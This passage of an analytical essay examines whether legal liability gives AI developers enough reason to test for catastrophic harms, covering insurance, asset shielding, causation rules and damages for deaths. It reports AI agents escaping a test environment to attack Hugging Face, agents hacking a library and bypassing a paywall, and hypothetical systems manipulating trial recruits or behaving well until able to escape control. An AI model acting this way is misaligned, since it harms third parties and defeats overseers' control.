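Anthropic has told investors much the same. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes another warning, that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". These warnings show that Anthropic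 isn't relying on insurance to pay for a catastrophe, but they aren't evidence that one is likely. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out.

Insurance has already fallen short on a much smaller claim. In July 2026 a federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright class action (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*). Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover it (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company could easily afford the difference, since the whole settlement was a little over 1 per cent of its cash. But a policy may have too low a limit or exclude the kind of claim that arises, so adding a company's full insurance to its assets without reading the policies could overstate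 what claimants could reach.

Franzen found another disclosure in the prospectus that bears directly on testing. Some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators expose it to uncapped liability for certain claims by third parties. These agreements increase the number of people who might have a claim on Anthropic's assets without increasing the assets available to pay them.

### The race for market share

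Trout had expected, and argued in earlier work, that inability to pay would be the industry's main problem. To his surprise, he concluded that other pressures were "equally if not more significant". These include the race for market share, the temptation to leave costly safety research to competitors, the overconfidence of founders, and the damage that one firm's accident would do to all the others.

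Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies, OpenAI and xAI, had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. He supports this intuition with an argument about the race between AI companies rather than with evidence. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so a company that fixes this gains an advantage over its competitors. Customers hardly notice a lower risk of a rare catastrophe, so money spent on reducing that risk brings in little business and may also delay a launch.

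This weakens the hope that a company will prevent a ruinous disaster to protect its future profits. A start-up also risks falling behind, losing its investors and having to sell itself. Trout thinks managers often care more about this more immediate threat than about a remote risk of ruinous liability. If so, trying to survive can make a company less careful about catastrophes.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance, and his article recommends making some of it compulsory. He says the company did not fund the research. His conclusion about the race doesn't obviously serve his employer, since the usual argument for compulsory insurance is that those liable may be unable to pay. But he argues that insurers could also correct the other pressures.

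His ranking seems right for a $20 billion accident at one of the richest developers, which could pay in full but would still have reasons to rush. It is less convincing for a disaster costing trillions, where competition and the developer's inability to pay in full both encourage too little testing.

### Who paid for earlier disasters

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states that wanted to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying after that. They could not have paid that much at once. Within days, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid for much of the settlement. Because the annual payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, the states gained a financial interest in the industry's survival.

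The Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers and cost BP about $65 billion before tax in clean-up, fines and compensation. BP suspended its dividend and sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of property. Its shareholders bore most of the cost. Its partners in the well contributed several billion dollars, and American taxpayers bore a share because BP could deduct part of its payments from its taxable income. Claimants reached a very large sum, but the defendant was one of the world's biggest oil companies and kept selling oil throughout.

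PG&E entered bankruptcy expecting more than $30 billion in claims from fires that its equipment had started, and left it in 2020 after settlements of $25.5 billion. Insurers, and investors who had bought insurers' claims, received $11 billion, and local governments received $1 billion. A trust for the fire victims received the remaining $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, so the victims' compensation depended partly on the company's share price. The trust has paid them roughly 70 per cent of what it found they were owed.

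After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owed far more than it could pay. Japanese law put no limit on its liability but required it to have only ¥120 billion in insurance or other security for the plant. By 2023 the government estimated the total cost of compensation, clean-up and dismantling at ¥23.4 trillion (about $160 billion), nearly 200 times the required security. The state took control of TEPCO in 2012 and has advanced the money for compensation. TEPCO and other nuclear companies are to repay it over decades, partly from their customers' electricity bills.

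Most of this money came from future sales, shareholders or the state, and little from cash the companies had at the time. Cigarette makers could rely on addicted customers, and TEPCO's customers still needed electricity. An AI developer's customers could switch to a competitor much more easily, so its future sales are worth less to claimants. Even with those advantages, the largest of the four bills was about $206 billion, spread over 25 years. A disaster costing trillions would far exceed what any company has ever paid.

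### Moving assets out of reach

The figures so far apply only if a company keeps its assets within claimants' reach. The shipowners limited what claimants could reach by putting each tanker in a separate company. This works because of limited liability, under which a company's owners, including a parent company, ordinarily lose only what they invested. If SpaceX keeps xAI as a separate subsidiary, for example, people harmed by xAI's models might be unable to collect from the rocket business. A court can ignore the separation ("piercing the corporate veil"), but usually only if the owners have abused it.

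*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) looked for signs that companies deliberately use small corporations to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries with different levels of worker exposure to hazardous substances, as the threat of lawsuits over slow-developing diseases was growing. The number of small companies rose faster in the more hazardous industries. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. Hazardous industries might have changed in other ways over those years, so the study is suggestive rather than conclusive.

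Borrowing can have the same effect without a new company. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in data centres, borrows $40 billion against them and pays the money to its shareholders. If a disaster follows, the lender has first claim on the data centres, which leaves $10 billion for the victims. Courts can reverse a payment like this if it left the company unable to meet its debts, but a healthy company is largely free to borrow.

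Che and Spier (2008) found in *Strategic Judgment Proofing* that, for a given amount of borrowing, a company is more careful when its lender ranks ahead of accident victims than when the lender ranks behind them. A lender who will be repaid even after an accident charges less interest, so the owner keeps more of the profit when nothing goes wrong and has more to lose from an accident. But owners then borrow too much, because part of the cost falls on future victims. Che and Spier propose letting lenders rank ahead of victims only up to a fixed amount.

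A developer can also end up with few reachable assets for ordinary reasons. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, because it mostly rents computing from other companies. Claimants could not sell a computer that belongs to Microsoft or Amazon. Tully reports that Anthropic has started to buy some of its own chips, which would give claimants more to reach unless lenders take those chips as security.

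Bankruptcy can limit payments too, because it halts lawsuits and moves the claims into a single proceeding. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for claims that its talc powder caused cancer into a new subsidiary, which promptly filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023, because the subsidiary could draw on its parent's money and was not in financial distress. Courts sometimes stop these manoeuvres, but claimants may wait years for a ruling.

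The best evidence that such protection affects safety comes from pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's contaminated site only if the parent ran the polluting facility itself or a court can pierce the corporate veil. Some regional appeals courts had previously held parents liable on broader grounds, such as general control of the subsidiary. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little in others.

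In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used that difference by comparing toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants before and after the ruling, in regions where parents gained protection and in regions where they already had it. A national economic boom, or anything else that changed pollution everywhere, would have shown up in both groups. Emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent more where parents had gained protection. The plants appeared to be investing less in equipment and methods that reduce pollution, rather than producing more.

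The companies did not choose when or where the law changed, so this is much stronger evidence than a simple comparison of rich and poor firms. It supports the judgment-proof model's central prediction that companies take less care when claimants can reach less of their money. However, the 5 to 9 per cent rise in emissions is fairly modest, and factory emissions are routine and easy to measure. It would be a mistake to apply that percentage to an AI developer deciding whether to test for a catastrophe that has never happened.

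## Harms spread too thinly for lawsuits

A company with $200 billion in cash can do great harm and pay nothing for it if nobody sues or everyone who sues loses. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call such a company a disappearing defendant, even if it isn't hiding, to distinguish it from a judgment-proof one, which lacks the money to pay damages in full.

Compulsory insurance helps the victims of a company that cannot pay, but not people who never win a judgment. Those people need a cheaper way to sue or an easier way to prove what caused their loss. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point to Superfund, the American law on contaminated land, which makes a site's owner liable for clean-up without the usual proof of causation. When nobody can find the polluter, a fund financed largely by a tax on petroleum and chemicals pays for the clean-up.

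A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes and may also face victims who don't always win compensation. It may then skip a precaution that it would have taken with either problem alone. Suppose a company has $220 million that claimants could reach and a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm. A $10 million containment plan would cut the harm to $100 million. If victims always sue and win, the company's average cost is $20 million with the plan and $22 million without it, so it buys the plan. If victims win only half the time, the averages are $15 million with the plan and $11 million without it, so the company doesn't buy it. A company that could pay the whole $1 billion would buy the plan even then, because going without would cost it $50 million on average. These numbers are invented, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove the general result for precautions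 that limit damage.

### Where claims fail

Most people with small claims never sue because it would cost too much. The federal judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Some AI incidents may also do too little damage to be worth suing over. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profit groups brought against five AI developers, describes an agent that tried to hack a university's digital library and another that got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Each target may have lost little more than some staff time.

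Victims also have to notice the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. If a chatbot steered someone towards a slightly worse loan, that person would have much less evidence that anything had gone wrong.

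The law doesn't recognise some large and obvious losses. When a gas leak at Aliso Canyon in California drove thousands of residents from their homes, nearby businesses lost their customers. The state's supreme court held in 2019 that those businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit such claims once it allowed them. Ramakrishnan's example of the defrauded customer reflects the same reluctance to compensate purely financial loss.

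Federal courts also require a concrete injury. The credit bureau TransUnion wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2021 the US Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses, but ruled that the other 6,332 could not sue.

If several companies could have caused an injury, the victim ordinarily has to show which one did. Many companies made the drug DES, which caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it during pregnancy, and few daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In 1980 California's supreme court let the daughters collect damages from each major manufacturer according to its share of the market. Other courts have mostly confined that rule to DES, whose makers all used the same formula. AI models, by contrast, differ from one another,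 and developers change them every few months.

Finally, customers may have signed away the right to sue together. In 2011 the Supreme Court enforced a clause that required a couple to take their dispute with AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax to individual arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required the same for most disputes with American users, unless the user opted out within 30 days. Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, which left the delivery company DoorDash facing almost $12 million in fees before any arbitrator had heard a claim. These clauses also don't bind people who never agreed to them, who would be most of the victims of a computer worm.

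### When the same harm happens anyway

Causation is especially hard to prove when the defendant's product adds to a risk that people already face. Suppose a product multiplies a background risk by R. For every case that would have happened anyway there are now R cases, so the share that the product caused is

(R − 1) / R

A claimant in a civil suit must show a probability above 50 per cent that the defendant caused the injury. If the only evidence is statistical, R has to be greater than 2. The table assumes that 1,000 people would have fallen ill without the product, that each case does $1 million of harm, and that everyone who falls ill sues.

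| R | Cases | Caused by the product | Probability for each claimant | Harm caused | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1,400 | 400 | 29% | $400 million | Nothing |
| 1.9 | 1,900 | 900 | 47% | $900 million | Nothing |
| 2.1 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 52% | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

When R is 2.1, the company pays for all 2,100 cases, including the 1,000 it did not cause. It would save $2.1 billion by lowering R to 1.9 but nothing more by preventing the remaining 900 cases, so a test that might show how to prevent them has no legal value to the company.

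Courts do not always apply this formula strictly. In 1995 a federal appeals court required evidence that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects, but other courts accept a smaller increase if something about the claimant, such as the absence of other risk factors, points to the product. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have also shown that the formula can understate a product's role. If a product causes someone to develop a disease at 50 instead of 70, it has harmed them, but a simple count of extra cases may miss that harm.

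### Rosenberg's proposal

In *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984), the law professor David Rosenberg suggested a way round the threshold. A company would pay each sick person exposed to its product a share of their loss equal to the probability that the product caused the illness, whether that probability was above or below 50 per cent. At R = 1.4, each of the 1,400 claimants would receive about $286,000, for a total of $400 million. At R = 2.1, the total would be $1.1 billion. Either way, the company pays for exactly the harm it caused and saves money for every illness it prevents. Rosenberg wanted courts to hear these claims as class actions, with standard schedules of damages, because separate trials over small probabilities would cost too much.

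The usual objection is that this pays the wrong people. At R = 1.4, the 400 people whom the product made ill would receive $114 million for $400 million of harm, and the other $286 million would go to people it never hurt. That is a serious fault to anyone who thinks tort law exists to make wrongdoers compensate the particular people they harmed. It matters much less if the aim is to make companies careful, because the company still pays for all the harm it caused.

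The practical objections are harder to answer. The bill is right only if nearly all the sick people take part; if one in ten does, the company pays $40 million. Someone also has to measure R, which takes large studies comparing people who used the product with similar people who did not. When hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot and its developer keeps changing it, a comparison group is hard to find, and the results may apply to a model that no longer exists.

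American courts have taken up the idea mainly in medicine. In 1983 Washington's supreme court allowed a claim over a late diagnosis that cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. The patient would probably have died anyway, so the claim would have failed under the ordinary rule.

### Asbestos, Agent Orange and opioids

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, so a $30 loss becomes worth suing over if 17 million people share it. The victims may still receive little of the money. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million for passing users' search terms to other websites. With about 129 million people in the class, each share would have been around four cents, so the money was to go to privacy groups and universities instead. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2019 because it was unclear whether the users had suffered a concrete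 injury. Such a settlement can still make a company more careful, but only if the sum is somewhat related to the harm.

Class actions work less well when the victims' circumstances differ. In 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected a settlement meant to resolve future asbestos claims nationwide. The settlement would have bound both people who were already dying and people who had no symptoms and might not know they had been exposed. Judges can instead consolidate similar cases for preparation before trial, but each claimant must still have a claim worth bringing and prove it.

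The RAND Corporation counted about 730,000 asbestos claimants by the end of 2002. Many had large losses, and asbestos leaves unusually clear evidence because mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, rarely has another cause. But the disease can take 40 years to appear, and many of the companies responsible had gone bankrupt by then.

Vietnam veterans could not prove that Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, had caused their cancers and their children's birth defects, because these also occurred in people who had never been near it. They also could not show whose product had harmed them, because the military had mixed different manufacturers' supplies. The companies settled with the class for $180 million in 1984, just before trial. The judge, Jack Weinstein, wrote favourably about proportional recovery, but he dismissed the claims of veterans who had left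 the class, since they could not prove what had made them ill. About 52,000 veterans or their survivors eventually received an average of $3,800. In 1991 Congress told the government to presume, when awarding veterans' benefits, that certain diseases came from Agent Orange.

People addicted to opioids rarely won against drug makers, which blamed doctors' prescriptions and the users' own misuse. States, cities and counties did better by suing over what the epidemic had cost them. Many called the epidemic a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. Drug makers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, although the nuisance theory was shaky. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, and Ohio's rejected similar claims in 2024.

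### Lost skills, bad information and crowds of agents

Gradual loss of skill would be as hard to litigate as the harm from Agent Orange. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop.

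If 40 per cent of patients had a growth, doctors went from missing growths in 11.6 of every hundred patients to missing them in 17.6, so R is about 1.5. Even if AI caused the whole increase, a patient with a missed growth could show only a 34 per cent chance that the AI was to blame, and nobody had switched it on for that patient's examination.

Degraded public information is hard to sue over for a different reason, because nobody owns it. A false statement about a named person may be defamation, but a false statement about vaccines or an election usually gives no individual a claim. Even a serious physical injury may not be enough. Two mushroom hunters who trusted an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants, and a federal appeals court held in 1991 that the publisher had no duty to check what the book said. A developer is in a weaker position than that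 publisher because its own model generates the answer, but courts have not settled the question. Courts are even less likely to compensate a general decline in trust, in which people stop believing genuine recordings because fakes are common.

Failures among many agents bring back the problem of several causes. Suppose ten companies' purchasing agents react to the same false rumour and buy all of a supplier's stock, when seven would have been enough to exhaust it. Each company can truthfully say that the shortage would have happened without its agent. Courts make an exception when two fires merge and either alone would have destroyed a house, and some might extend it here. But the customers who went without would mostly have small, purely financial losses, so few of their claims would get that far. The Hugging Face attack was an easier case because, although it involved hundreds of agents,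 one company ran them all and the victim noticed.

### When a state sues

A state can sue without a client who has suffered a large loss, and it has signed no arbitration clause. In a 2002 case against the restaurant chain Waffle House, the Supreme Court confirmed that an employee's agreement to arbitrate did not bind the federal agency suing over the employee's treatment.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, especially for children. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Other complaints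 include poor tax advice, harm to critical thinking, the collection of children's data, and agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa adds a count over how OpenAI tests its agents. Kansas's attorney general compared the joint effort to the opioid litigation (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

The suits rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies from misleading the public about their products. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) traces the approach to New Mexico's case against Meta, in which a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. New Mexico's statute allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the jury's penalty implies at least 75,000 violations. Per-violation penalties work well for diffuse harm because the state can collect them without proving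 what each person lost.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some of their demands would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. This restriction would restrain the company before a disaster, which damages cannot do. Idaho's complaint cites "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

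OpenAI says that it has built industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It will probably also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers and that the people harmed were already in crisis. News coverage through November reported no ruling in any of the eight cases. Florida's similar suit, filed in June, is further along. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and the state then asked for a temporary injunction. The suit also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users about cognitive decline, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

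California went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the public nuisance theory. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that the state wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

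If developers come to expect such suits, their ranking of tests should change. In the earlier three-hazard example, raising the chance of payment for the diffuse loss from 2 to 50 per cent would raise that test's value to the developer from $10 million to $250 million, twice the value of the injuries test. The eight suits are only weak evidence of such a change, because their most prominent examples are deaths and injuries, for which families were already suing. Lost critical thinking and bad tax advice come much further down the list. And because the main charge is deception, a developer could reduce its exposure by promising less about safety, without making its models any safer.

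## Losses that damages cannot make good

Suppose an AI developer had unlimited money, and everyone with a valid claim against it sued and won. It would still pay too little for some harms, because a court may order it to pay much less than the victims lost. If L is the sum that courts would award for a harm H, the share of a test's social value that reaches the developer is

q × min(L, A) / H

For a developer that always pays and can always afford to, this is simply L / H.

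Money can't bring back the dead, but that alone need not distort how a developer ranks its tests. If courts made the developer pay $14 million for each death, it would have good reason to test for fatal errors. The ranking is distorted when awards are much lower than that, or when nobody is left to claim them.

### What courts pay for a death

Under the old common law, nobody could claim damages for a death. Many American states changed this by statute in the nineteenth century. According to Posner and Sunstein (2004), in *Dollars and Death*, dependents in some states now recover the support they would have received, while in others the estate recovers what the person who died would have earned, minus their living expenses. Posner and Sunstein write that most courts also award something for pain before death and for the family's distress, but Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident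 Law*, writes that English and American courts do not ordinarily compensate a family's grief.

Courts awarding damages for a death mostly leave out the value of the life to the person who lost it. Only five states allowed damages for that when Posner and Sunstein wrote. Elsewhere, the formal rules allow little more than funeral costs for a retired person with no dependents who dies without pain. The US government's September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which still pays people who fell ill after the 2001 attacks, follows similar principles. When someone dies, it starts from their lost earnings and deducts a share for what they would have spent on themselves. The fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the latest update to that deduction.

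Juries often find ways round the rules, so awards vary enormously. Posner and Sunstein's examples include $7.5 million for a nine-month-old baby and $10,000 for a 77-year-old. In a sample of cases from 2001 in the 75 largest American counties, the mean award was about $3.8 million but the median was only $961,000. After subtracting life insurance and similar payments, the original September 11 fund paid an average of just over $2 million for each death, according to its administrator's *Final Report* (Feinberg, Biros and colleagues).

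### What regulators count

American regulators use a different figure, the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Viscusi (2000), in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life*, explains how economists estimate it. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year for $500 more pay, they are trading risk for money at $5 million per death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. At that rate, 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a risk that would kill one of them on average.

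The table compares these figures for an accident that kills 100,000 people. It raises the older awards by 80 per cent, roughly the increase in American consumer prices since 2001.

| Measure | Per death, 2025 dollars | 100,000 deaths | Share of regulators' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median court award | $1.7 million | $170 billion | 12% |
| Average September 11 award | $3.6 million | $360 billion | 25% |
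| Mean court award | $6.8 million | $680 billion | 48% |
| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | $1.42 trillion | 100% |

A developer's total bill depends on the mean award, so the median would understate it. But a few huge verdicts pull up the mean, and plaintiffs often receive less than the jury awarded. After 100,000 deaths, the parties would probably agree on a standard schedule of payments, so the September 11 figure is the most useful of the three. Even that figure may be too high, because the victims of the attacks earned more than most Americans. At that figure, the developer would pay about $1.06 trillion less than the regulators' value of the lives lost.

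The size of this gap is uncertain. In 2003 one branch of the Department of Transportation valued a life at $3 million, which was less than the mean court award. The department's figure has since risen nearly fivefold, while prices have less than doubled. If court awards have also risen faster than prices, the table overstates the gap.

Low awards also matter less once a disaster exceeds a real developer's ability to pay. At $3.6 million per death, a developer with $200 billion would run out of money after about 56,000 deaths, and beyond that point higher awards would not increase what it paid. For an accident that killed 1,000 people, it would pay $3.6 billion instead of the $14.2 billion implied by the regulators' value, and it could easily afford the difference. Low awards therefore discourage testing most for accidents that would kill hundreds or thousands of people.

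### Why the right payment is not the right compensation

Viscusi opposes court awards of $14.2 million per death because the value of a statistical life measures how much to spend on preventing a death, not how much money the survivors need. If a product had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing its buyer, few buyers would pay $500 extra so that their families would receive $5 million if they died, and most people choose far less life insurance than that. If courts awarded such sums, customers would pay for this unwanted insurance through higher prices.

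Shavell gives the example of a child's death. Injurers might have to pay $2 million for them to be careful enough. The parents' grief may be immense, but it doesn't necessarily make extra money more useful to them, so they might choose to insure only the $10,000 cost of a funeral. If the risk of death is 0.1 per cent, insurance for the full $2 million would cost them $2,000, compared with $10 for the funeral. An award of $2 million therefore gives the parents more insurance than they would have bought, but an award of $10,000 gives the injurer far too little reason to be careful.

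He proposes separating the two payments. The injurer would pay $10,000 to the parents and a $1.99 million fine to the state, which could then lower taxes. A developer facing such fines would still neglect fatal harms unless it counted the fines alongside damages when ranking its tests.

Posner and Sunstein would have courts count the dead person's own loss, which they estimate would at least double average awards. For AI accidents, Viscusi's objection about prices applies mainly to the developer's customers, because someone who had never used the model and was killed by a computer worm would not have paid for the insurance through the model's price.

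Viscusi does support using the value of a statistical life in court to decide whether a company was negligent. A jury could use it to judge whether a skipped precaution would have been worth its cost, then set compensation in the usual way. This could keep firms careful even if awards were fairly low. In Ganuza and Gomez's example, a firm met the negligence standard as long as it stood to pay at least 37 per cent of the harm. The firm's incentive is the same whether it pays less because it is poor or because the court undercounts the harm. The mean court award in the table would keep that firm careful, but the September 11 award would not. The causation requirement, which the example leaves out, would weaken the incentive.

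### When victims could also prevent the harm

D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013), in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria*, find a problem that remains even when the injurer pays in full. They consider accidents that either the injurer or the victim could prevent alone. In their example, preventing a fatal accident would cost the injurer 20 or the victim 40. If neither prevents it, the victim dies and the injurer pays 100 to the heirs.

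The cheapest solution is for the injurer to take care. The threat of paying 100 seems enough to ensure this, but the victim has an even stronger reason to avoid the accident, because the victim gets nothing from money paid to heirs. Each side can skip its precautions if it expects the other to be careful, which saves the injurer 20 or the victim 40. It is stable for either side alone to take care once both expect it, so the same law can lead to a total cost of 20 or 40.

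There is also an equilibrium in which each side is careful only some of the time. If the death counts as a loss of 100, the injurer takes care 60 per cent of the time and the victim 80 per cent. Both are careless 8 per cent of the time, and the average total cost is 52, the highest of the three equilibria. D'Antoni and Tabbach suggest that this kind of interaction explains why drivers usually stop at pedestrian crossings in parts of the United States and Canada, while pedestrians in Italy and Israel have to wait for a gap.

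If money could repair the harm, compensation slightly above 60 would solve the problem. The victim's remaining loss would be less than 40, so the victim would stop taking precautions and the injurer would have to take them. Shavell's fine doesn't reduce the victim's loss, because it goes to the state. For deaths, D'Antoni and Tabbach suggest penalising the injurer for carelessness whether or not an accident happens. They also find that higher damages make the cheaper arrangement more likely to emerge over time but don't guarantee it.

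A developer could also neglect a medical chatbot's dosing errors because patients guard against them. If frightened patients check every dose with a pharmacist, few will die and few families will sue. The developer's legal exposure will look small, so it will give its dosing test low priority, even if one test would cost much less than millions of checks. Such precautions matter less for a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, which most victims could do little to prevent.

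### Harms without a claimant

Some losses leave nobody with a claim. Under rules that pay only for lost support, a disaster that wiped out whole families could cost a developer less per death than one that left widows and orphans. The extreme case is human extinction, after which, as Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, nobody would be left to sue. The chance of payment, q, is then zero, and so is the developer's exposure. The earlier comparison of a $60 billion disaster with the end of civilisation assumed that both were equally likely to lead to payment. Without that assumption, exposure rises with the size of the harm, levels off at the developer's ability to pay, and eventually falls to zero.

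Regulators can still put a dollar value on preventing human extinction, provided the risk is small. At $14.2 million per statistical life, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth about $14 to each American, or nearly $5 billion in total. Viscusi warns against using the figure for large risks, because people cannot pay millions of dollars to escape near-certain death.

A developer's exposure could also fall in disasters far short of extinction. Weil, a law professor who favours liability for AI developers, notes that a disaster might leave courts unable to function. In the three-hazard example, the catastrophe test was worth $12.5 million to the developer when q was one half. If courts had a one in five chance of still functioning after the catastrophe, q would fall to one tenth and the test would be worth $2.5 million, a quarter of its cost.

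People not yet born have very limited rights to sue. In 1977 the Illinois Supreme Court let a child sue over a faulty blood transfusion that her mother had received years before the pregnancy. In 1991 New York's highest court rejected a similar claim by the granddaughter of a woman who had taken DES. People who would never be born because of a disaster have no claim at all. Counting their lives as a loss increases H but not L, so the developer receives an even smaller share of the test's value.

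Damage to democratic institutions is different because the victims are alive and the courts may still work. Weil says nobody could bring a tort suit over election interference as such, though he doubts that AI poses a large risk of it. Someone with a private loss may still have a claim. In 2023 Fox News paid Dominion, a maker of voting machines, $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit over false claims that its machines had rigged the 2020 presidential election. The suit concerned harm to Dominion's business, and voters who had lost confidence in elections received nothing. A developer ranking tests by exposure would therefore test for false statements about companies and candidates, and could ignore a model that undermined trust in elections without defaming anyone.

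### Could tests for smaller harms catch the larger ones?

A developer might still reduce extreme risks by accident if the harms it can be sued for have the same causes. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and cannot recruit enough people honestly. It manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. A company could pay these ordinary claims, but a more capable system with the same tendency to manipulate people might do far more damage. Weil uses this link to argue for punitive damages. The same link means that a developer worried only about lawsuits might test for manipulation anyway.

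In the three-hazard example, suppose a $10 million test for manipulation would halve the risk of both the litigated injuries and the catastrophe. The developer would value the test at $137.5 million and rank it first. Society would gain $2.75 billion, mostly from the reduction in catastrophe risk, which the developer would hardly value.

But the developer might have a cheaper way to reduce the lawsuits. Suppose a $1 million filter would also halve the risk of the injuries by blocking some of the outputs that lead to them, but would not change the model's tendency to manipulate. The filter would save the developer $124 million after its cost, compared with $127.5 million for the deeper test. The developer would still choose the deeper test, but only because it expected to pay something after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would leave no courts or claimants, the deeper test would save only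 $115 million, and the developer would buy the filter.

So the harms must have a common cause, and the developer must have a reason to look for it when it could just treat the symptom. The smaller harms must also happen, or at least show up in tests, before the large one does. Weil accepts that a system more aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system would produce few of the lawsuits or test failures that were supposed to give warning.

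Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that smaller harms linked to the extreme ones will be easy to find. He is criticising Weil's proposal for punitive damages, but a developer choosing tests would face the same difficulty. The link is fairly plausible for deception and for agents that exceed their instructions, since both can cause minor trouble in everyday work. The attack on Hugging Face may be an early example. The link is much weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. A developer could fix every dosing error and defamatory answer that might lead to a lawsuit and still not know whether its model could help design a virus.

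## How test results become evidence against the tester

Running a test can raise q, the chance that a harm leads to payment, because the test leaves a record. The value of a test has so far been based on q staying the same. A developer that ranks its tests by legal exposure therefore also has to consider whether it wants to know the result.

### From a test result to a verdict

Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot for patients sometimes recommends dangerous doses, and emails the result to a manager. The company launches the chatbot anyway, a patient dies, and the family sues. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial (discovery), so the family's lawyers will probably get the email. It helps them prove that the developer could have foreseen the death. If managers knew about the danger and ignored it, a jury may add punitive damages. The company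 can't safely delete the email once it expects a lawsuit, because courts penalise parties who destroy evidence.

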